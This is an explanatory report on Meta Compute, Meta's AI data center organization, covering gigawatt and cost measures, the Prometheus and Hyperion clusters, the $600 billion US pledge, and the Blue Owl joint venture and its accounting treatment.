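# Meta Compute: Meta's program to build AI data centers

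## Meta Compute in brief, and how AI data centers are measured

Meta Compute is the organization inside Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, that plans, builds and runs the company's AI data centers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced it on January 12, 2026, with the aim of building tens of gigawatts of capacity this decade and hundreds over time. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms creates new organization to lead its AI infrastructure buildout* (2026), its work ranges from chip design and software to the daily operation of the data centers, and a separate group handles long-range planning and supplies. Its two original heads reported directly to Zuckerberg, according to Mann's *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz*. Meta pays for the sites with its own money and with money from outside investors who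 finance particular projects.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of electricity. Meta alone is aiming for capacity of that order by 2030. "Hundreds of gigawatts" would exceed the average consumption of the US industrial sector, which *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) put at 120 gigawatts in 2025.

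### Training, inference and clusters

The models behind chatbots are very large sets of numbers. During training, computers work through an enormous body of text and adjust those numbers step by step until the model predicts the text well. Training a recent leading model takes about 10^26 calculations, by Ostrovsky's figures. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years. Developers use several times as much computing on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release as on the final training run. The computing used for the leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

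Inference is running a finished model to answer users. One chatbot answer takes roughly 100 trillion calculations, so a training run takes as much computing as about a trillion answers. At a billion answers a day, inference would use that much in under three years. AI agents, which work through long tasks for users, read and write far more than chatbots do, so they need far more computing.

Most of this work runs on GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed them to draw images, and they suit AI because they do thousands of calculations at once. Meta also designs its own family of chips, called MTIA, mainly for inference. It does so because mainstream GPUs are built for large-scale training and are less cost-effective at inference, according to WebWire's *Infrastructure Explained*, a Meta press release from June 2026.

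A cluster is a large number of GPUs networked so that they can work on one job. In Nvidia's current systems, 72 GPUs share a rack-scale unit, with links so fast that they act as a single processor, and a cluster joins thousands of these units. Prometheus, Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, spreads hundreds of thousands of GPUs over several buildings (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, *Inside Prometheus*, 2026). Because the GPUs work in step, a fault in one machine can slow or stop the whole training job.

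Inference is easier to spread across locations, because different machines can answer different users. Those machines don't need to be near the users either. In an example from Epoch AI's explainer on data centers, a model in Texas answers someone in Tokyo. The signal takes about 50 milliseconds to make the trip, while the model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. A company can therefore build where it finds land and electricity, with little concern for distance from big cities.

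### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt is a billion watts. Watts are a unit of power, the rate at which a site uses electricity, rather than the total it uses over time. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so one gigawatt equals the average demand of about 830,000 homes.

The industry measures AI data centers in gigawatts partly because electricity is hard to get. A developer can order more chips, but a site can run only as many as its power supply allows, and few places can supply a gigawatt at short notice. Gigawatts also remain a usable measure when the hardware changes, while GPU counts mean little across generations because a new GPU may do several times the work of an old one and draw more power.

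For the same reason, a gigawatt is a poor measure of how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months, while Ostrovsky found that data centers' power requirements double about every year. Two one-gigawatt sites built a few years apart can therefore differ greatly in what they can train.

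A figure in gigawatts can also refer to either IT capacity or the power for the whole site. IT capacity is the power available to the computers. The whole site needs more, for cooling, lighting and losses in its electrical equipment. The ratio of total power to IT power is called the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical PUE of around 1.3 for large AI sites. Estimates vary with the method. Epoch AI uses 1.4 for a site at peak operation and 1.14 in a model of annual energy bills.

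When a company announces "one gigawatt" without further detail, it may mean a gigawatt of computers, which would need a supply of 1.3 or 1.4 gigawatts. Or it may mean a site with a one-gigawatt supply, which can power only 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts of computers.

GPUs use only part of the IT power. In Epoch AI's breakdown, based on Nvidia's GB200 generation, a server draws 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside it, because it also holds ordinary processors and network links. Switches and other equipment between the servers multiply that figure by 1.14, and the building's overhead multiplies it by another 1.4. At peak, the whole site therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, so about 41% of the site's power reaches them.

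### From one gigawatt to GPUs and dollars

The brokerage Bernstein published a cost model on October 5, 2026 that allows a full conversion. 财联社's *海外研选* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model, gives the inputs. Bernstein assumes a site with one gigawatt of total power and a PUE of 1.15, where the server racks use 90% of the IT power. The racks are Nvidia's newest, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which each hold 72 GPUs, draw about 220 kilowatts and cost about $7.52 million.

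| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power left for the racks | 1 GW ÷ 1.15 × 0.9 | about 783 megawatts |
| Number of racks | 783 megawatts ÷ 220 kilowatts | about 3,557 |
| Number of GPUs | 3,557 × 72 | about 256,000 |
| Site power per GPU | 1 GW ÷ 256,000 | about 3.9 kilowatts |
| Cost of the racks | 3,557 × $7.52 million | about $26.8 billion |
| Land and buildings | Bernstein's estimate | about $4.5 billion |
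| Power, cooling and other building equipment | Bernstein's estimate | about $8.2 billion |
| Whole site | sum of the costs | about $39.5 billion |

The 3.9 kilowatts per GPU includes the GPU's share of cooling, networking and everything else on the site. The whole site costs about $154,000 per GPU, of which $55,000 is for the GPU itself. Land and buildings make up little more than a tenth of the total.

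The GPU count depends on the assumed overhead. With Epoch AI's peak factors of 1.14 and 1.4 instead of Bernstein's, the same gigawatt would hold about 205,000 of these GPUs, a fifth fewer. Bernstein's PUE is close to a good yearly average, so its GPU count is probably somewhat high for a site that must run at full load in hot weather.

The cost of a one-gigawatt site varies less with the choice of chip than the price of a rack does. A Google system built on its own TPU chips costs about $2.69 million, a little over a third of the price of a Rubin rack. But it draws only about 80 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt site holds about 9,783 of them, and Bernstein puts the site's total cost at $39 billion. This comparison doesn't account for differences in how much computing each site can do.

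Published costs per gigawatt nonetheless range from under $10 billion to $60 billion, mostly because they include different things. The lowest figures are too low to include the chips. *Meta announces its first data center in Canada* (Collins, 2026) puts the cost of Meta's planned one-gigawatt site in Alberta at about $9 billion, a third of Bernstein's estimate for the racks alone. *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) gives builders' estimates of $10 million to $20 million per megawatt, or $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, which is about the same as Bernstein's estimate for a site without computers.

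Estimates that include the computers are much higher. Bloomberg Intelligence put a one-gigawatt data center in Abilene, Texas, at $30.7 billion, including $17.1 billion for chips and servers and only $180 million for land, as IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026) reported. The ten items in the report add up to about $29.1 billion, so the breakdown is approximate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity for a typical site, which would cost between $27 billion and $33 billion per gigawatt of total power. In Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, the definition of a gigawatt alone changes the estimate from about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power to closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of site power.

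Nvidia's figure is the highest, at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein's estimate at the time was $35 billion, and its analysts suggested that Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive GPUs, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Chip suppliers also give a narrower figure, the revenue they could hope to earn from each gigawatt, which Broadcom and AMD put at roughly $15 billion to $20 billion.

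Even a single analyst's estimate can change quickly. In June 2026, Bernstein estimated that a Rubin site would cost about $47 billion, as reported by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October, the estimate had fallen by almost $8 billion, partly because Bernstein expected lower prices for the fast memory beside each GPU and partly because it had stopped counting some external storage as part of the rack.

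With those cautions, if Meta bought everything at the prices in the October figure, 20 gigawatts would cost about $790 billion. That is the least capacity that Zuckerberg's aim of "tens of gigawatts" can mean. Meta's total capital expenditure in 2025 was $72 billion.

### Capital expenditure, depreciation and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on things that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads this cost over the years of use. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex.

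A hypothetical company's business brings in $50 million of cash a year. It buys a small data center for $30 million, spending $24 million on servers that will last six years and $6 million on a building that will last thirty. Its capex for the year is $30 million, which leaves free cash flow of $20 million. But depreciation for the year is only $4 million on the servers and $0.2 million on the building, so its profit before tax is still almost $46 million.

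The next year the company spends $60 million on two more such data centers, before the first has earned anything. Free cash flow is now minus $10 million, so the company must draw on savings or borrow. Depreciation has risen to $12.6 million, which leaves a profit of over $37 million. An investor who looked only at profit would see a moderate decline and miss that the company is spending more than it takes in. If the company stops building in the third year, free cash flow recovers at once, but the depreciation continues for years.

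Meta's reported capex includes principal payments on finance leases, as EconoTimes' *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026) notes. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase on credit. Equipment leased this way enters the capex figure gradually, as Meta pays off the principal, rather than in the year it arrives.

Depreciation is a far larger cost than electricity for an AI data center. Bernstein's $39.5 billion site, written off evenly over six years, costs about $6.6 billion a year, while its electricity costs about $1.3 billion, even at the fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The gap depends on how long the chips stay useful, which nobody yet knows for the current generation. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost of a gigawatt of IT capacity, including the cost of capital, at $8.5 billion. That would rise to about $13 billion if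 the computing equipment lasted only three years and fall to about $7 billion if it lasted seven. Companies depreciate their servers over different periods. 财联社 lists six years for Google, five for Amazon and four to five for Meta.

Meta is a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centers. Spending has strained these companies' cash. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

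Unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Meta entered 2026 without a cloud business that rents computers to other companies. Cloud customers can pay directly for a new data center and use capacity that its owner turns out not to need. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising and could recover the cost of its AI machines only through its own products, by improving the choice of posts and ads or by drawing people to its AI assistant. Any gigawatt those products did not need would have stood idle, at a cost of several billion dollars a year in depreciation.

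## 2024 to 2025: the first gigawatt sites and the $600 billion pledge

By late 2024 Meta had more than 20 data centers, built mainly to run its social networks. They stored photos and messages and ran the software that selected the posts and ads each person saw. Until 2022 Meta ran its AI on ordinary processors and chips of its own design, then switched to Nvidia's GPUs.

On December 4, 2024, Meta and the state of Louisiana announced a $10 billion AI data center in Richland Parish, a farming area of about 20,000 people. Meta planned 4 million square feet of buildings on 2,250 acres, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized*. A company director told Fortune (2024) that it would be Meta's largest AI data center, with 500 permanent jobs. Construction was to start that month and finish in 2030, according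 to ITPro's *Meta just unveiled plans to spend $10 billion*.

Ten billion dollars was too little for the site Meta planned. Zuckerberg originally described it as a "2GW+" project, according to Sherwood News. At the builders' estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, two gigawatts would cost $20 billion to $40 billion, excluding GPUs. Meta has since raised its commitment to more than $50 billion for a campus with 5 gigawatts of IT capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

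Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's total capital expenditure was $39.2 billion in 2024, and that in January 2025 Zuckerberg announced plans to invest as much as $65 billion that year, well above analysts' estimates. Meta planned to end 2025 with over 1.3 million GPUs, according to W.Media's *Meta to invest over US$ 600 billion in AI data centers* (2025).

### Llama 4 and Meta Superintelligence Labs

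Meta's Llama language models had made it the leading developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but it then lost that lead to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) called this the company's real wake-up call. Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not restore Meta's position. Zuckerberg was unhappy with the model, and Meta delayed a larger one, Behemoth, because its leaders had doubts about what it could do.

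Zuckerberg responded by reorganizing the company's AI work and hiring aggressively. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On June 30 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that brought Meta's AI teams together under Wang. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human abilities. Capital Brief linked the new division to the setbacks with Llama 4 and to staff departures.

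Meta's models trailed those of the leading labs even though its advertising business generated about $100 billion a year in cash, according to Patel and his co-authors. Zuckerberg tried to attract better researchers by offering them more computing capacity, or "compute", for their experiments. The new labs would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher", he wrote in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Meta to invest 'hundreds of billions' in new multi-gigawatt AI data centers* (2025).

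### Zuckerberg names Prometheus and Hyperion

That post was part of a thread that Zuckerberg published on July 14, 2025, on Threads, Meta's network for short text posts. He said Meta would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centers, and he named two of its clusters, Prometheus and Hyperion. PYMNTS's *Meta Investing 'Hundreds of Billions of Dollars' in AI Infrastructure* quotes the thread at length. Zuckerberg said Prometheus would come online in 2026 and Hyperion would "be able to scale up to 5GW over several years". He said Meta was also building more "titan clusters", just one of which would cover much of the footprint of Manhattan. He added that Meta had "the capital from our business to do this".

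Prometheus was the project in Ohio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025). Hyperion was a new name for the Louisiana site. The site's stated capacity had risen from over two gigawatts to as many as five in about seven months.

The thread left the size of both clusters unclear. Zuckerberg introduced Prometheus as the first of "several multi-GW clusters", so a Reuters story in New India Abroad called it a multi-gigawatt data center. But he also cited a report that Meta was on track to open the first cluster of more than one gigawatt, which is a lower threshold. He gave five gigawatts as Hyperion's maximum but no completion date, and he did not specify whether the figure meant IT capacity or the power supply for the whole site.

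Sherwood News saw the names partly as branding, since OpenAI's five-gigawatt Stargate project was getting most of the publicity. Meta's shares rose 0.9% after the news, which Sherwood News took as a sign that investors worried more about too little AI spending than too much, though a rise that small is weak evidence. Two weeks later, on July 30, Meta told investors to expect "another year of similarly significant CapEx $ growth in 2026" (Fortune, 2025).

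### The White House dinner

The earlier figure of "hundreds of billions" had no end date, but Zuckerberg gave one on September 4, 2025, at a White House dinner for technology executives. President Donald Trump, seated beside him, asked how much Meta would spend over the next few years. Zuckerberg said "Oh gosh" and then estimated "at least $600 billion through '28 in the US", according to Mediaite's *'It's Embarrassing'*.

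Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025) reported that an open microphone later picked up Zuckerberg apologizing to Trump as reporters were leaving the room. He told the president he hadn't been ready and "wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with". Many people who mocked the remark online took it to mean he had made up the figure to please Trump.

Zuckerberg gave a different explanation in a Threads post quoted in TelecomLive's *'Wasn't sure which number he was asking about'*. He wrote that he had briefed Trump on two figures, over $600 billion through 2028 and "a significantly higher number through the end of the decade", and that at the dinner he hadn't known which one Trump was asking about. He added that Meta might well invest even more if AI progress kept accelerating.

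Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, supported this account at a Goldman Sachs conference, where she was scheduled to speak on September 9 (Meta, 2025). According to TheCFO's *Meta CFO clarifies Mark Zuckerberg's $600bn AI investment*, she said the $600 billion was the "total envelope" of Meta's planned US investment from 2025 through 2028. It covered data centers and everything else that supported the US business, including hiring and operating costs. Li called the figure "the best line of sight we have today" and said Meta had no "perfect crystal ball".

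The investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives checked whether such a total was plausible. Its *Notes and thoughts on Meta and Microsoft discussion at GS Communicopia* estimated that Meta's worldwide operating costs, excluding depreciation, would be $450 billion to $500 billion over those four years. If three quarters of that were spent in the US, it would come to about $350 billion. Capital expenditure of roughly $60 billion a year in the US would add about $250 billion, for a total of $600 billion.

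Li spoke after the dinner, so her explanation doesn't prove that the figure existed before it. But the newsletter's estimate shows that Meta could reach $600 billion without an extraordinary increase in spending, which makes Zuckerberg's explanation more believable than the idea that he invented the number on the spot. Well over half of the $600 billion in this estimate is the ordinary cost of running the company.

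### What Meta pledged in November 2025

Meta put the figure in writing on November 7, 2025, in a post titled *How Meta's Data Centers Drive Economic Growth Across the US*. Meta promised over $600 billion for the United States "by 2028". The money was for AI technology and infrastructure, and for "workforce expansion". The summary at the top of the post gives the figure as $600 billion, without "over" or a date, and the purpose as "American infrastructure and jobs". In *Meta says it will invest $600 billion in the US*, Engadget traced the number to the September dinner and found the announcement light on specifics.

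The post gives no starting date, and "by 2028" could include that year or stop before it. The choice makes a large difference to the yearly average:

| Years counted | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 through 2028, as Li described it | 4 years | $150 billion |
| 2026 through 2028 | 3 years | $200 billion |
| 2026 and 2027 only | 2 years | $300 billion |

In October 2025, Meta forecast $116 billion to $118 billion of expenses and $70 billion to $72 billion of capital expenditure for the year. These total almost $190 billion worldwide, though the sum counts some money twice because the expenses include depreciation on earlier purchases. On Li's definition, the pledge called for a yearly average close to what Meta was already spending, while meeting it over two years would have required a large increase.

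Meta also did not specify which costs count. "Workforce expansion" suggests that at least some salaries do, but it might cover only new employees, only AI staff or everyone on the US payroll. In September, Li had included hiring and operating costs across the whole US business, but Meta did not repeat her definition in the November post, which is about AI and data centers.

Outside investors may pay for a data center that Meta then rents, as at Hyperion under an October 2025 joint venture. Meta could count the construction cost, its rent or both toward the pledge. Counting both would include much of the construction cost twice, since the rent repays the investors for it. Without a rule for such cases, outsiders cannot check precisely whether Meta has kept the pledge.

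Many press accounts described the pledge too narrowly. PYMNTS' headline was *Meta to Invest $600 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US*, and W.Media's headline also assigned the whole sum to data centers, although its article quoted Meta's broader wording. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote in a passage about AI infrastructure that Meta planned to spend "another $600 billion in the next two years", which shortened the period and left out the operating costs. After the September dinner, Atlas News' *S003-EEUU LIDERES TECH ELOGIAN TRUMP CENA CASA BLANCA* (2025) had wrongly attributed the $600 billion to "Meta and its peers".

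These differences affect how much data center capacity the pledge could pay for. At Bernstein's October 2026 estimate of $39.5 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion would pay for about 15 gigawatts. The $250 billion of capital expenditure in the MBI Deep Dives estimate would pay for about six, and some of that money must go to other things, such as replacing old servers.

The $600 billion pledge is not Meta Compute's budget. Meta published it about two months before Zuckerberg announced the organization, and it covers only the United States in the years to 2028. Meta Compute's target is in gigawatts and extends to the end of the decade and beyond, and its projects include a site in Canada.

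### The case for building early

On Meta's quarterly call with investors on October 29, 2025, Zuckerberg explained why he wanted so much capacity so soon. He acknowledged that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive, with predictions ranging from a few years to seven or more. According to the transcript, Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he thought Meta was right "to aggressively front-load building capacity" so that it would be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computers to improve its existing business. In the worst case, it would slow new construction "while we grow into what we build".

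Zuckerberg had made the same argument more bluntly in a podcast interview in September. He conceded that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he saw a greater risk in building too slowly. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* (Smith, 2025) reports his example of a company that plans for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three. He said such a company would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

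This argument depends on how much money Meta would lose if it built too early. On the October call, JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked how the company weighed its spending against earnings and free cash flow, and whether it had a target for its cash holdings. Li had no targets to share and said the 2026 budget was unfinished. Zuckerberg said Meta had repeatedly built what it considered an aggressive amount of capacity, then found profitable uses for more than it had. He described the social networks and the advertising business as "compute-starved" because Meta was diverting many of their resources to future projects.

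Li gave some evidence that more computing improves advertising. Meta trains very large models to predict which ads will interest people, but they cost too much to run every time someone opens an app. It therefore uses them to train smaller models, which choose the ads. Meta was also testing a new model for that final step that used more computing and data than its predecessors. In tests on Instagram, it raised conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups after an ad, by more than 2%. Meta's advertising revenue was $50.1 billion in a single quarter, so even a small improvement can be worth a great deal. But gains from the next increment of computing can't establish that advertising could profitably use several gigawatts if the AI labs turned out not to need them.

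Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta might build more computing capacity than it could use. He said outside companies asked almost every week to rent capacity or to use Meta's models through a paid service. Meta had not yet agreed to this, but it could if it overbuilt. Otherwise, it would have built a couple of years ahead of its needs and would take "some loss and depreciation" until its own demand caught up.

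That loss could be large for chips. Bernstein's one-gigawatt site contains $26.8 billion of server racks. If Meta wrote them off evenly over four to five years, they would lose $11 billion to $13 billion of their value in two idle years. Newer chips would probably also come out in that time. Land, buildings and power connections last much longer, so Meta can prepare them early at far less risk.

Li described such a plan, saying that Meta was "staging data center sites" so that it could add capacity quickly when needed, and forming partnerships that would give it options for later years. This approach reduces the cost of a mistaken forecast only if Meta waits to order the chips. In the same remarks, Li said that capital expenditure would grow by a notably larger amount in 2026 than in 2025, and that Meta also needed capacity for 2027 and 2028.

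In the third quarter of 2025, Meta could still pay for its expansion from its own business. It spent $19.4 billion on capital expenditure and had $10.6 billion of free cash flow left. It held $44.4 billion in cash and securities, against $28.8 billion of debt. Even so, Li told investors that the company was also turning to "additional pools of cost efficient capital".

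## October 2025: the joint venture that finances the Louisiana site

On October 21, 2025, eight days before that call, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm whose clients include pension funds and insurers. The funds hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%, so outside investors will pay for most of the buildings at Hyperion, the Louisiana campus. The venture owns the campus, and Meta will rent it.

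Each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs, according to Meta (2025). The Blue Owl funds' share is about $21.6 billion and Meta's is $5.4 billion. The budget covers the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not servers. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) gives the campus's capacity as 2.064 gigawatts. The cost is therefore about $13 billion per gigawatt, close to Bernstein's estimate for a site without computers. At Bernstein's prices, the server racks for that capacity would cost another $55 billion. The venture's budget covers less than half of the five gigawatts Meta now plans there.

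### Where the $27 billion comes from

Meta contributed the land and the unfinished buildings. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture then paid Meta about $3 billion so that the two contributions matched the 80/20 split. If $7 billion bought 80%, Meta's 20% was worth about $1.75 billion. Together with the $3 billion payment, that values the assets Meta contributed at roughly $4.75 billion, of which it got back well over half in cash.

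Blue Owl's side borrowed most of its money through Beignet Investor LLC, a company set up to hold the 80% stake. Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds, the largest corporate bond issue in history according to *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026) by the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group that has opposed parts of the project. That is more than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the costs, probably because the bondholders must receive interest for several years before Meta starts paying rent.

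Blue Owl's own investment is much smaller. Susan Stevens Miller, a lawyer for the Alliance and another nonprofit, put it at about $3 billion in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The Alliance's report treats the whole initial $7 billion as Blue Owl's equity. But Meta said debt would fund part of the capital Blue Owl raised, so the lower figure is more plausible.

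Morgan Stanley arranged the bond sale as a private offering, so Beignet Investor does not have to publish the regular financial reports that US regulators require of public companies. PIMCO, a bond manager owned by the German insurer Allianz, bought $18 billion of the bonds, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy. BlackRock and PGIM, another asset manager, were also among the largest buyers. In all, 384 funds bought bonds, including some ordinary mutual funds, so many small savers own a little of Hyperion's debt.

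Meta's rent will pass through several companies before it reaches these investors. A Meta subsidiary will pay Laidley LLC, which owns the campus. Laidley belongs to the joint venture, which will pass most of the money on to Beignet Investor. Beignet Investor will pay the bondholders before it pays Blue Owl.

S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself, according to Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit*. They pay 6.58% interest, while Meta's own bonds due in 2053 cost it about 5.44%, according to *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million in the first year, and Meta will bear most of it through its rent. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) noted that the bonds rose by about ten points when trading began, which suggests that buyers would have accepted a lower rate. The money cost more than Meta's ordinary borrowing,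 although Li had spoken of "cost efficient" capital. In return, Meta got the right to leave early and kept the debt out of its accounts.

### The lease and the guarantee

The leases begin in 2029, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to US regulators for the first quarter of 2026. Each lasts four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. The initial terms commit Meta to about $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. Meta also took on much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, which draws on S&P's analysis, Meta must pay full rent even if the buildings are late, in exchange for later credits, and must cover any costs above 105% of the budget.

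Four years of rent cannot repay a $27.3 billion bond, so without further protection the bondholders would have depended on the value of the campus in 2033, when Meta can first leave. Meta removed most of that risk with a residual value guarantee, a tenant's promise to cover the shortfall, within limits, if a building is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

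The agreed sum, or threshold, starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus, slightly more than the bonds, and falls over time. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it during that time, and certain other conditions are met, Meta must pay the difference between the building's fair value and its threshold. Meta's announcement and quarterly report do not list those conditions or the schedule for lowering the threshold.

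### If Meta leaves in 2033

Suppose Meta declines to renew any of the leases after the first four years. It has paid $12 billion in rent, some of which repaid principal, so Beignet Investor now owes its bondholders $22 billion. The threshold has fallen to $25 billion. Demand for AI computing is weak, and the buildings sell for their fair value of $15 billion.

Meta must then pay the missing $10 billion. The sale and the guarantee together bring in $25 billion, which repays the bondholders in full and leaves $3 billion for the venture's owners. Without the guarantee, the bondholders would lose $7 billion and the owners would receive nothing. The table shows how the result changes with the sale price.

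| Sale price | Meta's guarantee payment | Paid to bondholders | Left for the venture's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | none | $22 billion | $8 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $22 billion | $3 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $22 billion | $3 billion |

Meta therefore bears nearly all of the loss if the buildings sell for less than the threshold. In the middle case, it has paid $22 billion for four years' use of the campus, plus any loss on its own 20% stake. The bondholders lose money only if Meta cannot pay, if the guarantee's conditions are not met, or if the threshold falls faster than the debt. According to Miller, the guarantee covers Blue Owl's investment and a profit as well as the bonds. If the buildings gain value, Blue Owl gets most of the gain.

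The Alliance for Affordable Energy describes the deal as shifting most of the economic risk to Blue Owl and its investors, and Meta as free to leave in 2033 without substantial penalties. That is true only if the buildings hold their value, in which case Meta would have less reason to leave. The right to leave could still save Meta money. In the example, if Meta had no use for the campus, it could pay $10 billion to leave instead of about $12 billion in rent for the next four years.

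### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

A company that controls another entity must combine that entity's assets and debts with its own. Control usually depends on the owners' votes, but the Hyperion venture is a "variable interest entity", for which accountants look at the contracts instead. Under US rules, Meta must include the venture in its accounts if it both directs the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance and stands to absorb losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the venture.

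Meta could plainly incur large losses from the venture, so the remaining question is who directs the activities that most affect the venture's results. Meta concluded that these are decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual buildings, and that it does not have the power to make them. Meta manages construction and the property, but it judged that these tasks affect the results less.

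On March 31, 2026, Meta's balance sheet therefore showed only its stake in the venture, at $2.37 billion. Adding the $27.3 billion of bonds would have increased Meta's reported long-term debt by almost half.

Meta will record a liability for the rent when the leases start in 2029, but it has to count renewal periods only if it is reasonably certain to renew. It must record a liability for the guarantee only if a payment is probable, and it has judged that none is. Meta would owe a payment only if it stopped renewing, but it could still leave out both the later rent and the guarantee, because "reasonably certain" is a high standard. If Meta had a 70% chance of renewing, for example, renewal would not be reasonably certain and a payment would not be probable. A real chance of a payment of many billions would then appear only in the notes to the accounts.

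Those notes put Meta's maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion. Its stake, the first-term rent and the full guarantee account for about $42.7 billion, and the remaining $3.3 billion or so is construction money Meta has yet to contribute. Meta would lose the full amount only if it paid all the rent, the buildings then proved worthless, and the guarantee was still at its starting level.

### The objections and Meta's answers

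Jonathan Weil, a Wall Street Journal columnist who questioned Enron's accounts before its collapse, criticized this accounting treatment in November 2025. He wrote that the outcome looked "too good to be true, and it probably is", in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Accounting of Its Louisiana Data Centre ‘Strains Credibility’*. He doubted that other tenants could easily use buildings designed for Meta's AI needs. Meta judges that remarketing the campus matters most and that it does not control the remarketing. Weil's point weakens that argument, because the harder the campus is to rent to anyone else, the more its income depends on Meta's own decision whether to renew.

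Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), accepted the treatment but listed it in the 2025 annual report as a critical audit matter, a label for particularly difficult judgments. EY wrote that checking Meta's conclusion was "especially challenging". The Wall Street Journal, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, called the listing a red flag and said such a flag was rare for a single high-profile transaction. IFR, a financial news service, interpreted the listing as a sign that the decision was borderline.

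The accounting writers deepquarry and McKenna disagreed in *Beyond the hype*. Auditors must report such matters whenever a significant item requires especially difficult judgment, and the label does not mean that the auditor found the accounting aggressive. They took no position on whether Meta was right. Their reading of the label is better, since EY gave a clean opinion. But the rules leave room for judgment, and another auditor could have reached the opposite conclusion on the same contracts.

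Rating agencies have been more concerned with disclosure. On February 23, 2026, Moody's criticized "limitations" in what the largest data center companies publish about their liabilities and referred to the Hyperion deal, according to IFR. Only S&P had rated the bonds, although issuers of large corporate bonds usually seek several ratings. Meta publishes the main figures, including the $28 billion threshold and its maximum exposure. An analyst can add these to Meta's debt but cannot calculate what leaving in a given year would cost without the schedule for the threshold.

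In January 2026, Democratic senators including Elizabeth Warren asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators led by the Treasury secretary, to investigate AI-related debt as a possible danger to the financial system. According to the Alliance for Affordable Energy, they argued that deals such as Meta's make it easier for companies to "obscure the true nature of their balance sheets". Meta says the venture's purpose is "strategic optionality and flexibility" while AI markets develop. Both accounts can be true, because the short leases that give Meta flexibility also reduce the liability it must record.

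On January 14, 2026, Miller, acting for the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked Louisiana's Public Service Commission to investigate the venture. Entergy, the local utility, is building power plants for the campus under a 15-year contract with Laidley, but Meta can now leave after four years. Miller argued that if it does, other electricity customers, who have no part in the financing, might have to pay for the plants. The commission had approved the plants on August 20, 2025, when Laidley was still a Meta subsidiary. Beignet Investor was registered in Delaware the same day.

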